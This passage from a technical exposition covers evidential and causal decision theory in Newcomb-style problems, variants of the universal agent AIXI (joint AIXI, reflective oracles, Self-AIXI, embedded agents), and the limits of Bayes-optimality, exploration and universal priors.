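Savage's theory needs states whose probabilities don't depend on the act, and $s$ doesn't qualify if $P(s\mid a)$ differs from $P(s)$. Two rules compete for this case. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the percept, and causal decision theory imagines setting the action from outside, which removes the factor $P(a\mid s)$:

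$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a),\qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

They differ only in whether the action changes the agent's belief about $s$.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before the agent chooses.

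| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time and, before conditioning on the agent's choice, the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Under the evidential rule, taking one box is worth $0.99\cdot 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$, and taking both is worth $0.01\cdot 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\cdot 1{,}000=11{,}000$. Under the causal rule, the probability that the box is full stays at ½ whatever the agent does, so taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. This difference of 1,000 is the same for any prior.

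With these payoffs, the evidential rule favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems like this are therefore fairly common, since employers predict whether staff are trustworthy and parents predict what their children intend, imperfectly but better than by chance. Someone with access to an AI system's source code could predict its actions much more accurately. Philosophers disagree about how many boxes to take. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured both and 21.3% favoured one.

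In the toxoplasmosis problem, the evidential answer looks odd. A parasite makes its hosts ill and also attracts them to cats. Half of all agents have it, and infected agents pet a kitten 80% of the time, healthy ones 20% of the time. Illness has utility −10 and petting has utility 1. By the evidential rule, petting is worth $0.8\cdot(-9)+0.2\cdot 1=-7$ and not petting is worth $0.2\cdot(-10)=-2$, so the agent leaves the kitten alone. By the causal rule, petting is worth −4 and not petting −5, so the agent pets it. Petting doesn't cause infection, so refusing seems to give up a pleasure without making illness any less likely.

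### Three rules for a sequence of decisions

An agent that acts repeatedly can also treat its future actions as evidence. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish three rules, which give the next percept these probabilities:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{action-evidential:}\quad&\textstyle\sum_s\mu(s\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h_{<t}a_t)\\\text{policy-evidential:}\quad&\textstyle\sum_s\mu(s\mid h_{<t},\pi_{t:m})\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h_{<t},\pi_{t:m})\\\text{causal:}\quad&\textstyle\sum_s\mu(s\mid h_{<t})\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h_{<t}a_t)\end{aligned}$$

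Here $\mu$ is a joint model of the hidden state, the actions and the percepts, and $\pi_{t:m}$ is the event that all the agent's actions from cycle $t$ to its last cycle $m$ agree with the policy $\pi$. The action-evidential agent treats its next action as evidence about the world, while the policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence. Past actions count as evidence under all three rules, because the history $h_{<t}$ contains them and the model assigns them probabilities. So even the causal agent differs from AIXI, which learns nothing from its past actions themselves.

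Each rule computes values backwards, as expectimax does, and requires a policy that is best by the same rule after every history. Without this requirement, an agent that dislikes rain and follows the policy-evidential rule might plan to do something very improbable if it rained, because conditioning on that plan would make rain less likely. Such a plan usually fails the requirement, because the improbable action would not be the best one once it was raining.

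A policy-causal rule would add nothing. Intervening on future actions removes their probabilities given $s$ from the calculation, leaving

$$\sum_s\mu(s\mid h_{<t})\sum_{e_{t+1:m}}\mu(e_t\mid s,h_{<t}a_t)\,\mu(e_{t+1}\mid s,h_{1:t}a_{t+1})\cdots\mu(e_m\mid s,h_{<m}a_m)$$

The probabilities of the later percepts sum to 1, leaving the causal rule's formula. Conditioning, however, keeps the factors $\mu(a_i\mid s,h_{<i})$ for the future actions. These factors can differ between hidden states, so they can change the agent's belief about $s$ even before it has acted.

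Everitt and colleagues programmed the rules and ran them on five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent about looking, both boxes |
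| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

The contract costs \$300,000 and obliges the agent to pay \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. The agent can sign before the predictor makes its prediction. A causal agent knows that without the contract it will take both boxes, which it values at 501,000. Once it has signed, taking one box is better whatever the opaque box contains. Signing also causes the predictor to expect one box, so the agent ends up with 700,000. An evidential agent already expects 990,000 without the contract.

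In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look inside the opaque box before it chooses. If it looks, even an evidential agent takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Looking and then taking both boxes is worth \$501,000, so the evidential agent would pay up to \$489,000 not to look. A Bayesian agent that treats its actions as inputs rather than evidence never has a reason to refuse free information.

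### The kitten and the doctor

In the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. If it doesn't go, it is certain to meet a kitten when healthy but has only a 20% chance of meeting one when infected. The agent is equally likely to visit the doctor whether or not it is infected, so that choice gives no evidence about infection. Meeting a kitten lowers the probability of infection from ½ to $0.1/0.6=1/6$.

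By the causal rule, petting is then worth $\tfrac56\cdot 1-\tfrac16\cdot 9\approx-0.67$, and not petting is worth −1.67. By either evidential rule, petting would raise the probability of infection to 4/9, while not petting lowers it to 1/21. The resulting values are:

| Rule | Pet the kitten | Leave the kitten | Skip the doctor | See the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | **−0.67** | −1.67 | −4.40 | **−4** |
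| Action-evidential | −3.44 | **−0.48** | −4.29 | **−4** |
| Policy-evidential | −3.44 | **−0.48** | **−3.55** | −4 |

The action-evidential agent assigns probability 0.4 to being ill without meeting a kitten, and 0.6 to meeting a kitten and leaving it alone. It therefore values skipping the doctor at $0.4\cdot(-10)+0.6\cdot(-0.48)\approx-4.29$. The policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on its plan to leave any kitten alone, which lowers the probability of being ill without meeting a kitten to 10/31.

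Everitt and colleagues explain this by saying that an agent that would leave a kitten alone is less likely to have the parasite. This doesn't quite fit their definition, in which the agent conditions on its actions agreeing with the plan. An infected agent that never meets a kitten can't break a plan about kittens, so agreement should have probability $0.8+0.2\cdot 0.2=0.84$ for an infected agent and 0.8 for a healthy one. Agreement would then be slight evidence of infection, skipping the doctor would be worth −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor.

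The published result differs because every agent in the model must act in both cycles. An ill agent without a kitten still chooses between two actions that have no effect. The model gives each action probability ½, and only one agrees with the plan, so the probability that an infected agent acts in agreement with the plan falls to 0.44. The two evidential rules differ, but in this example they lead to different behaviour because of an irrelevant action. If the agent instead conditioned on a disposition that it has whether or not it meets a kitten, the informal explanation would hold. The probability of infection would be 0.2, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2.

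### Arguments for each rule

Defenders of the causal rule point out that the opaque box is already full or empty, and that taking both boxes brings \$1,000 more in either case. An evidential agent would take both boxes if it saw that the opaque one was full or saw that it was empty, yet it takes only the opaque box when it doesn't know. Savage illustrated why this seems irrational with a businessman who would buy a property whichever party won the election, and so should buy it before knowing the result.

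Evidential decision theorists reply that dominance reasoning fails when the choice changes the probabilities of the columns in the decision table, as it did for the student who decided not to study for her exam. Causal decision theorists answer that studying causes a pass, whereas taking only one box doesn't put money in it.

The best argument for the evidential rule is that its followers do better in Newcomb's problem. A hundred of them would collect about \$99 million, while a hundred causal agents would collect about \$1.1 million. A causal agent also agrees beforehand that it would be better off as a one-boxer, and will pay \$300,000 to become one. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards a disposition to choose badly.

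Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by which agent gets the most utility. They conclude that the causal rule fails in Newcomb's problem and the evidential rule fails in the toxoplasmosis problem, so neither can be the final answer. But they seem to apply a different standard in each problem. One-boxing counts as better because agents who take one box end up richer on average. By that standard, leaving the kitten alone is also better, since agents who do so average −2 and those who pet it average −7. Petting is better only if the agent's health is held fixed, and by that standard taking both boxes is better too.

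Both verdicts would follow from a standard based on what depends on the agent's decision procedure, which includes a prediction based on the agent's program but not a parasite. Timeless and updateless decision theory aim at something like this, but Everitt and colleagues note that neither had an explicit formal definition at the time of their paper. Their own causal graphs also omit the purely logical link between two agents running the same program.

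Evidential theorists can also dispute the kitten case with the tickle defence. Suppose the parasite affects behaviour only through an urge the agent can notice. Once the agent has taken the urge into account, petting gives no further evidence of infection, so the evidential rule also recommends petting. By the same reasoning, an evidential agent would take both boxes if it already knew everything the predictor had used.

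### What AIXI would do

The causal rule needs more information than the probabilities of actions and percepts. Everitt and colleagues show that any model can be replaced by one with a single hidden state and the same probabilities for all histories. The evidential agents act as before, but the causal agent can no longer separate what its action causes from what the action reveals about the hidden state, so it acts like the action-evidential agent. In Newcomb's problem, the new model includes only that a million follows one-boxing 99% of the time. Whoever builds the model has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and there is no general principle for doing so.

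AIXI's formula alone doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because an environment in its class is just a set of percept probabilities for every history and action. One environment in the class tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. Another makes the contents match the action 99% of the time, which is chronological because the agent sees the contents only after it acts. Suppose the agent plays 20 rounds, taking one box in some and both in others, and the contents match its action every time. The matching environment gives this a probability of $0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$, and the coin environment gives it about one in a million. Unless its prior strongly favours other explanations, AIXI will treat one-boxing as the way to get a million dollars, even though it never counts its actions as evidence.

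In a single round of Newcomb's problem with no relevant experience, AIXI's choice depends on its prior. If AIXI sees what is in the boxes before choosing, it takes both, because no environment in its class can make the contents depend on a later action.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter study what happens if AIXI predicts its own actions by the same method as its percepts. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$. Its hypotheses are distributions $\lambda$ over complete histories, including the agent's behaviour. To predict a percept, it conditions on the action:

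$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\lambda(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

The factor $\lambda(h_{<t}a_t)$ includes the probabilities of all past actions and of the one the agent is considering. Hypotheses that assigned this action a high probability gain weight, just as state G did when the agent considered pulling the risky lever. Joint AIXI otherwise plans like AIXI, so it is a form of the action-evidential rule. It plans ahead but doesn't treat the later actions it intends to take as evidence about the present.

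Counting the agent's actions as evidence matters only if the hypotheses link the agent to its environment. Suppose each hypothesis combines a policy with an environment, and its prior weight is the product of separate weights for the two. An action then changes the weights of the policies but not those of the environments, and the mixture's percept probabilities are the same as AIXI's, up to a constant factor.

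Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward. AIXI learns it easily, because if the copying environment has a weight of $2^{-10}$, it keeps at least that weight whatever the agent does, and AIXI can mispredict at most ten rewards. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the rewards it receives goes to zero as the sequence grows. They derive this from an earlier result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before.

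Every hypothesis in joint AIXI must predict the actions as well as the rewards, so none can consist of the copying rule alone. A hypothesis that applies the copying rule to rewards and treats actions as coin flips loses half its probability at every action, while a program that happens to print the right actions loses none. If that program then stops before printing the reward, it adds to the missing probability instead of supporting the correct prediction. An adversarial sequence of actions can make this happen repeatedly.

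No program can generate such a sequence. Joint AIXI's own actions are not computable either, so Wyeth and Hutter have no guarantee about them and assume the worst case. They point out that joint AIXI may never choose these actions, so the result doesn't show that it would behave badly when choosing for itself.

Renormalising the joint distribution by Solomonoff's method repairs the failure for deterministic environments. The probability of the correct next percept then converges to 1, even if the actions are malicious, provided the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open. They also have no bound on how quickly joint AIXI learns, whereas AIXI has one that holds for any actions. They think these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to build a separate mixture for environments.

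They also describe a compromise, which turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before mixing. The mixture still includes hypotheses in which agent and world are linked, but its weights depend only on how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts, so the agent's actions don't count as evidence for or against any of them. The compromise dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's, meaning that the probability it assigns to the percepts is always at least a constant fraction of the probability either one assigns.

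### An agent that its own hypotheses leave out

Whether joint AIXI uses an evidential or a causal rule, its hypotheses don't include a world that contains joint AIXI itself. They are distributions that a program can approximate from below, and no such distribution describes joint AIXI's own behaviour. This is the grain of truth problem, which AIXI also has when its world contains another AIXI. Enlarging the class of hypotheses to include the agent doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the larger class changes the mixture and the best policy, and so changes the agent that must be included.

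Reflective oracles, the solution from 2016, break this circle. Each question to the oracle has the form "Does machine $T$, on input $x$, output the symbol $\alpha$ with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may consult the same oracle. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) require that there be numbers $q_\alpha$ that sum to 1, each no smaller than the probability that $T$ outputs $\alpha$. The oracle answers yes if $p<q_\alpha$ and no if $p>q_\alpha$. If $p=q_\alpha$, it may answer at random.

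The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a machine asks whether it will output $\alpha$ with probability greater than ½, then outputs $\alpha$ if the answer is no and something else if the answer is yes. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the machine outputs $\alpha$ with probability exactly ½, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. The numbers $q_\alpha$ also fill in the missing probability of machines that never finish, so the hypotheses always predict some next symbol. A machine can find $q_\alpha$ by repeated halving, with ten questions narrowing it down to a range of about a thousandth.

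The solution comes from *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, this solution lets a machine with the oracle compute a Bayes-optimal policy if a program can approximate the prior from below.

Wyeth and colleagues correct and extend the theory. They prove that when Bayesian players know the rules of a repeated game and have suitable priors over each other's strategies, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, each player ends up showing heads about half the time if both care almost only about the next round. A Bayesian agent has no reason to randomise unless both sides are exactly equally good, and the oracle's borderline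 answers can make them equally good. For games with unknown rules, the convergence proof covers agents that instead repeatedly draw an environment at random from their posterior and follow the best policy for that environment for a while.

All of this assumes that the players share one oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate agents. The assumption is more natural when an agent models itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach, reflective AIXI, excellent and perhaps underrated, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. They see the agent's unlimited computing power as a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Using a reflective oracle also doesn't settle whether actions count as evidence, because a machine with access to the oracle can compute percept probabilities with the actions either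 as inputs or as conditions.

### Agents that predict themselves

Elliot Catt, Hutter and others introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. This agent has a mixture $\zeta$ over policies as well as the mixture $\xi$ over environments. It doesn't search for the best plan. Instead, it predicts what it will do later and picks the best next action given that prediction:

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}V^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t}a)$$

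As the agent's history comes to include more actions chosen this way, the policy mixture $\zeta$ can learn to predict that the agent will keep choosing such actions. This mixture is separate from the one over environments, so an action is evidence about the agent's policy but not about the environment.

Suppose a Self-AIXI agent faces the two-round lever problem with a 0.4 chance of state G. It assigns equal probability to following the adaptive policy and to always pulling the safe lever. If it treats a risky pull as evidence about its own policy, it concludes that it is following the adaptive policy, and the pull is worth 1.1. If it doesn't update on the pull, it still expects to return to the safe lever half the time after a success, and the pull is worth only 1, the same as a safe pull. Wyeth and colleagues found that one equation in the original paper omits this update, which would make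 Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal agent. They think the omission was unintended because it conflicts with the rest of the paper.

The original proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, but gave no class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a class using a reflective oracle that the policies and environments share. They don't address a second assumption, about the agent's behaviour after histories it wouldn't itself produce, which nobody had shown to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* removes this second assumption by making the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability. If the agent's policy and the true environment are both among its hypotheses, its value eventually stays within a margin of the best attainable. The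 margin can't shrink to zero, because the agent never stops taking random actions.

Meulemans and colleagues go further and use a single mixture over universes, each of which describes an agent together with its surroundings. Their embedded agents treat themselves as part of the world, whereas Self-AIXI models itself but doesn't do this. The embedded agents choose by the action-evidential rule. Meulemans and colleagues say they use this rule because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and because it suits present-day AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions.

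Meulemans and colleagues' main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. An agent that treats its action as an input gains by defecting, whatever the copy does. An embedded agent that gives probability $q$ to the copy acting as it does values cooperation at $3q$ and defection at $q+5(1-q)$, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7. A universal prior links agents in this way without any special assumption, because a universe with two similar agents can use one program for both and so has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this prior always makes the agent's policy and its environment informative about each other.

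Their results on behaviour assume that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent must also give every action some probability after every history, because it can't condition on an action it considers impossible. Under these assumptions, they prove that embedded agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to others' actions. To show that a broad enough class of hypotheses exists, they use either a reflective oracle or their own reflective universal inductor, a universal predictor that the programs among its hypotheses can also use. They prove that such an inductor exists.

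The word "subjective" reflects a weakness. The agents' predictions become accurate along the history that actually occurs, but may stay wrong about actions they don't take. For example, two agents that have always cooperated may each believe that their own defection would indicate that the other is about to defect. This belief can be false, and neither will find out while both keep cooperating.

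## Judging whether the resulting agent is optimal

No policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's mixture than AIXI, because Hutter defined it that way. An agent with a terrible prior also has the highest expected reward under that prior, so this kind of optimality is no reason to expect good results in the true environment. Hutter and others have therefore looked for stronger kinds:

| Kind of optimality | Requirement | Does AIXI meet it? |
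|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimality | No policy has a higher value under the agent's own mixture | Yes, by definition |
| Pareto optimality | No policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Yes, but so does every other policy |
| Asymptotic optimality | In every environment, the agent's value approaches the best value attainable there | No |
| Top Legg–Hutter score | No policy has a higher value under a reference mixture | Guaranteed only if the reference mixture is its own |

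### Pareto optimality and admissibility

Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal whenever every environment has a positive weight. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in one, its weighted sum $\sum_\nu w(\nu)V^\pi_\nu$ would be higher than the Bayes-optimal policy's, which is impossible because the Bayes-optimal policy maximises this sum.

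Wald called decision rules with this property admissible; options without it are dominated. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus that a decision-maker should discard dominated actions if it can identify them at no cost. In the two-round lever example, four of the six policies are dominated. The adaptive policy, which repeats the risky pull only after a reward, earns 2 in state G and 0.5 in state B. No other policy earns more in G, and only always pulling the safe lever, which earns 1 in both states, earns more in B.

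Wald also proved a converse, the complete-class theorem. In its simplest form, for finitely many states and under mild conditions, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. In the lever example, always pulling the safe lever is Bayes-optimal if state G has a probability of at most ⅓, and the adaptive policy is Bayes-optimal if the probability is at least ⅓. Hutter's proof needs positive weights because if G has probability 1, pulling the risky lever twice whatever happens is also Bayes-optimal, although it is dominated.

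Wald's theorem supports using some prior but doesn't favour any particular one. Hutter also proves a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which means that a rival policy's weighted gains in some environments can't exceed its weighted losses in others. Compared with the adaptive policy, always pulling the safe lever loses 1 in state G and gains 0.5 in state B. With probabilities of 0.4 for G and 0.6 for B, the weighted loss is 0.4 and the weighted gain is 0.3. But the weights are the agent's own, so balanced Pareto optimality is equivalent to Bayes-optimality.

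### Why every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class

Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy does better than policy $\pi$ in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy" environment for $\pi$ that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ would and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse there, so it doesn't dominate $\pi$. The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one history and one action.

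For example, the adaptive policy dominates "risky, then safe" if G and B are the only states. The two policies act differently only after the risky lever has paid 1. Suppose there is also a third state, in which the risky lever pays 1 in the first round, but only the safe lever pays 1 in the second and the risky lever pays nothing. "Risky, then safe" earns 2 in this state and the adaptive policy earns 1, so neither dominates the other.

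Dominitz and Manski describe the general problem that a decision-maker who considers an unrealistically large set of states will wrongly classify some actions as undominated. In a class of environments as large as AIXI's, every policy is classified as undominated.

### When a Bayesian agent converges to the best value

A more useful guarantee would be that the agent eventually does as well as AIμ, which knows the environment. Hutter shows in his 2003 survey that no agent can achieve this in every environment. In one environment, a first action of 1 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and a first action of 0 leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In another, the actions have the opposite effects. Whatever an agent does first, it ends up in hell in one of the two. Hutter suggests that it may be fairer to count this as a single wrong decision, since the agent had no information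 on which to base its choice.

Learning can also be very slow even when there are no traps. Suppose only one of $2^{20}$ possible actions ever gives a reward. Whatever order the agent tries them in, the right one may come last, after about a million failures. The universal prior limits a predictor to about 20 mistakes on a deterministic sequence of 20 bits, but this guarantee doesn't apply to an agent choosing actions.

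Hutter therefore proves a conditional result. If some policy converges to the best value in every environment of a class, so does the Bayes-optimal policy for any mixture with positive weights on that class. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that succeeds and $\pi_\xi$ the Bayes-optimal one. Then

$$w(\mu)\bigl(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\bigl(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\bigl(V^*_\nu-V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\bigr)$$

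The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the middle sum and no term is negative. The second holds because no policy has a higher weighted value than $\pi_\xi$. Each gap on the right goes to zero, and so does their weighted sum, even over infinitely many environments, because rewards are bounded and all but finitely many environments together have very little weight. Dividing by $w(\mu)$ bounds the Bayesian agent's shortfall in the true environment $\mu$. For instance, if $\tilde\pi$ comes within 0.01 of the best value in every environment and $\mu$ has a weight of 0.05, the Bayesian agent comes within 0.2 of the best value in $\mu$.

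This version compares average rewards over longer and longer lifetimes. Hutter also proves a version for a single agent that lives forever and discounts its rewards. He divides the value from each cycle onward by the total discount weight of the remaining cycles, which makes it a weighted average reward. The proof uses posterior weights and works because the true environment's posterior weight doesn't shrink to zero.

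Ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, are one class with suitable policies. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles can act randomly for about $m^{2/3}$ of them, estimate the transition probabilities, and then follow the best policy for its estimates. With a million cycles, the random phase takes about 10,000, or 1% of the agent's life, and the error in the estimates is also of the order of 1%. With discounting, Hutter's proof requires the ratio of successive weights to approach 1, which geometric discounting doesn't satisfy, so that the agent eventually loses almost no reward by acting randomly for a short time.

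### Two levers with a 5% chance of success

Suppose an agent lives forever and gives state G a weight of 0.05. Let $s$ be the present cycle's share of the remaining discount weight. Compared with always pulling the safe lever, trying the risky one now raises the value by 0.5 in state G and lowers it by $0.5s$ in state B. Trying the risky lever now is therefore better than never trying it if the probability $p$ of state G satisfies $p>(1-p)s$.

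With a geometric discount of $\gamma=0.9$, the share $s$ is always $1-\gamma=0.1$. The threshold for $p$ is then $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)=1/11$, or about 0.091, which matches the Gittins index result. The agent's $p=0.05$ is below this, so it pulls the safe lever. That pull leaves both its belief and $s$ unchanged, so it makes the same choice in every later cycle. In state G, it gets 0.5 forever and never learns that it could get 1.

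With weights of $1/(t(t+1))$, the weights from cycle $t$ on add up to $1/t$, so the present cycle's share is $1/(t+1)$ and a trial becomes relatively cheaper as the agent ages:

| Cycle | Present share, $\gamma=0.9$ | Present share, weights $1/(t(t+1))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 19 | 10% | 5% |
| 36 | 10% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

From cycle 19 on, trying the risky lever is better than never trying it, but waiting is better still. Seen from the start of the agent's life, planning the trial for cycle $t$ raises the expected discounted total by

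$$0.025\cdot\frac{t-18}{t(t+1)}$$

compared with never trying. This is highest at $t=36$ and $t=37$, which tie exactly. The agent therefore pulls the safe lever for 35 cycles and then tries the risky one, or does so one cycle later. In state G it gets 1 from then on. In state B it loses 0.5 once and returns to the safe lever, which is the best policy there. Any positive $p$ leads to a trial eventually, at about cycle $2/p-4$ if $p$ is small. For $p=0.001$ this is cycle 1,996.

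Hutter's theorem covers the agent with the other weights but not the geometric agent. Under both discounts, a policy that tries the risky lever in cycle 1 acts optimally ever after in either state, but the theorem requires suitable policies to exist from the histories that the Bayesian agent actually produces. The geometric agent produces only safe pulls. After any number of them, trying the risky lever at once loses 0.05 in state B, and postponing the trial by even one cycle loses at least 0.05 in state G, so no continuation makes both losses approach zero. With the other weights, a trial in cycle $k$ loses $0.5/(k+1)$ in state B and nothing in state G, so the loss approaches zero as $k$ grows and the theorem's requirement is met.

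### What happens in all computable environments

In 2003, Hutter's main claim was that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. He later conjectured that AIXI's average shortfall from the best value goes to zero in every computable environment. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved this conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* and extended the result to any Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

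In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain that the key idea of Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They find this somewhat surprising, since people usually assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way. The lever example shows how a principled agent can still fail to explore. The geometric agent expects 0.4775 from trying the risky lever and 0.5 from leaving it alone, so it correctly maximises expected utility by leaving the lever alone and never learns the state.

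Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could do better in the class of all deterministic computable environments. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, its value converges to the best attainable, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall vanishes on average over time. A weakly optimal agent may keep exploring forever, as long as it explores less and less often.

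No agent is strongly optimal in this class, at least with a computable discount. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and, in one environment, "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" always pays 0. An agent that converges to the best value here must, from some cycle $T$ on, never choose "down" three times in a row, because its value at the start of such a run is at most $0.9^3\cdot 0.5\approx 0.36$. A second environment is identical except that, after cycle $T$, the third "down" in a row and every later "down" pay 1. Always choosing "down" is then worth $0.9^2=0.81$. The agent receives the same percepts as in the first environment, so it never discovers the difference and its value stays at 0.5 or less.

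For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent by adding occasional bursts of exploration to an agent like AIXI. Their agent is not computable. No computable agent can be weakly optimal, because a program could simulate the agent and always reward an action the agent does not choose.

With weights of $1/(t(t+1))$, no weakly optimal agent exists, although the lever agent learned the state with these same weights. The agent's horizon now grows with its age, so an environment can offer a valuable reward that the agent reaches only by choosing "down" from cycle $t$ to cycle $2t$. An agent that keeps making such runs loses a fixed amount on average if "down" is slightly worse, and an agent that stops making them may miss the reward. A growing horizon helped the lever agent because one pull was enough to learn the state, but it doesn't help an agent whose experiments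 must grow as fast as its horizon.

### Priors that make AIXI behave badly

The lever agent's doubts gave it some reason not to explore. Leike and Hutter construct universal priors under which AIXI either has no reason to prefer any action or follows an arbitrary policy chosen in advance.

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior is for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles and two actions. It uses a universal machine in which the first $m$ bits of every program determine, one bit per cycle, whether the environment receives the agent's action (0) or the other action (1). Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and affects only its own cycle, so the agent's actions don't change the probabilities of its percepts. Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine is unusual in having no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the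 result fails if we extend the agent's lifetime without changing the machine.

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy $\pi$. Start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the new mixture is

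$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\nu$ has a weight of 0.5 and $\xi$ a weight of 0.05, which rescale to probabilities of $1/1.1\approx 0.909$ and 0.091. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to every percept, so no evidence can change these probabilities. A deviation has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most 0.091 under $\xi'$. Following $\pi$ is worth the same under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever its average reward under $\xi$ is expected to be more than 0.1.

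If $\pi$ always pulls the safe lever, which pays 0.5, the agent never tries anything else. Leike and Hutter also give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, so does a dogmatic AIXI, which is worse than guessing at random. The threat of future punishment doesn't affect an agent that cares only about the next reward.

Leike and Hutter show that, for a finite lifetime, every policy is the only Bayes-optimal behaviour under some universal prior. This fits Wald's theorem, from which one would expect each policy to be Bayes-optimal for some prior, since none is dominated in AIXI's class of environments.

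One response is to rule out unnatural machines. A machine might count as natural if it and a standard reference machine can each simulate the other with a short translator. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because one of the translators takes $m$ bits. But it would hardly exclude a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$, which needs only about four bits in one direction and little more than a description of $\pi$ in the other. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only shifts the problem to choosing the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid a reference machine by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, but found that none exists.

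### The Legg–Hutter score

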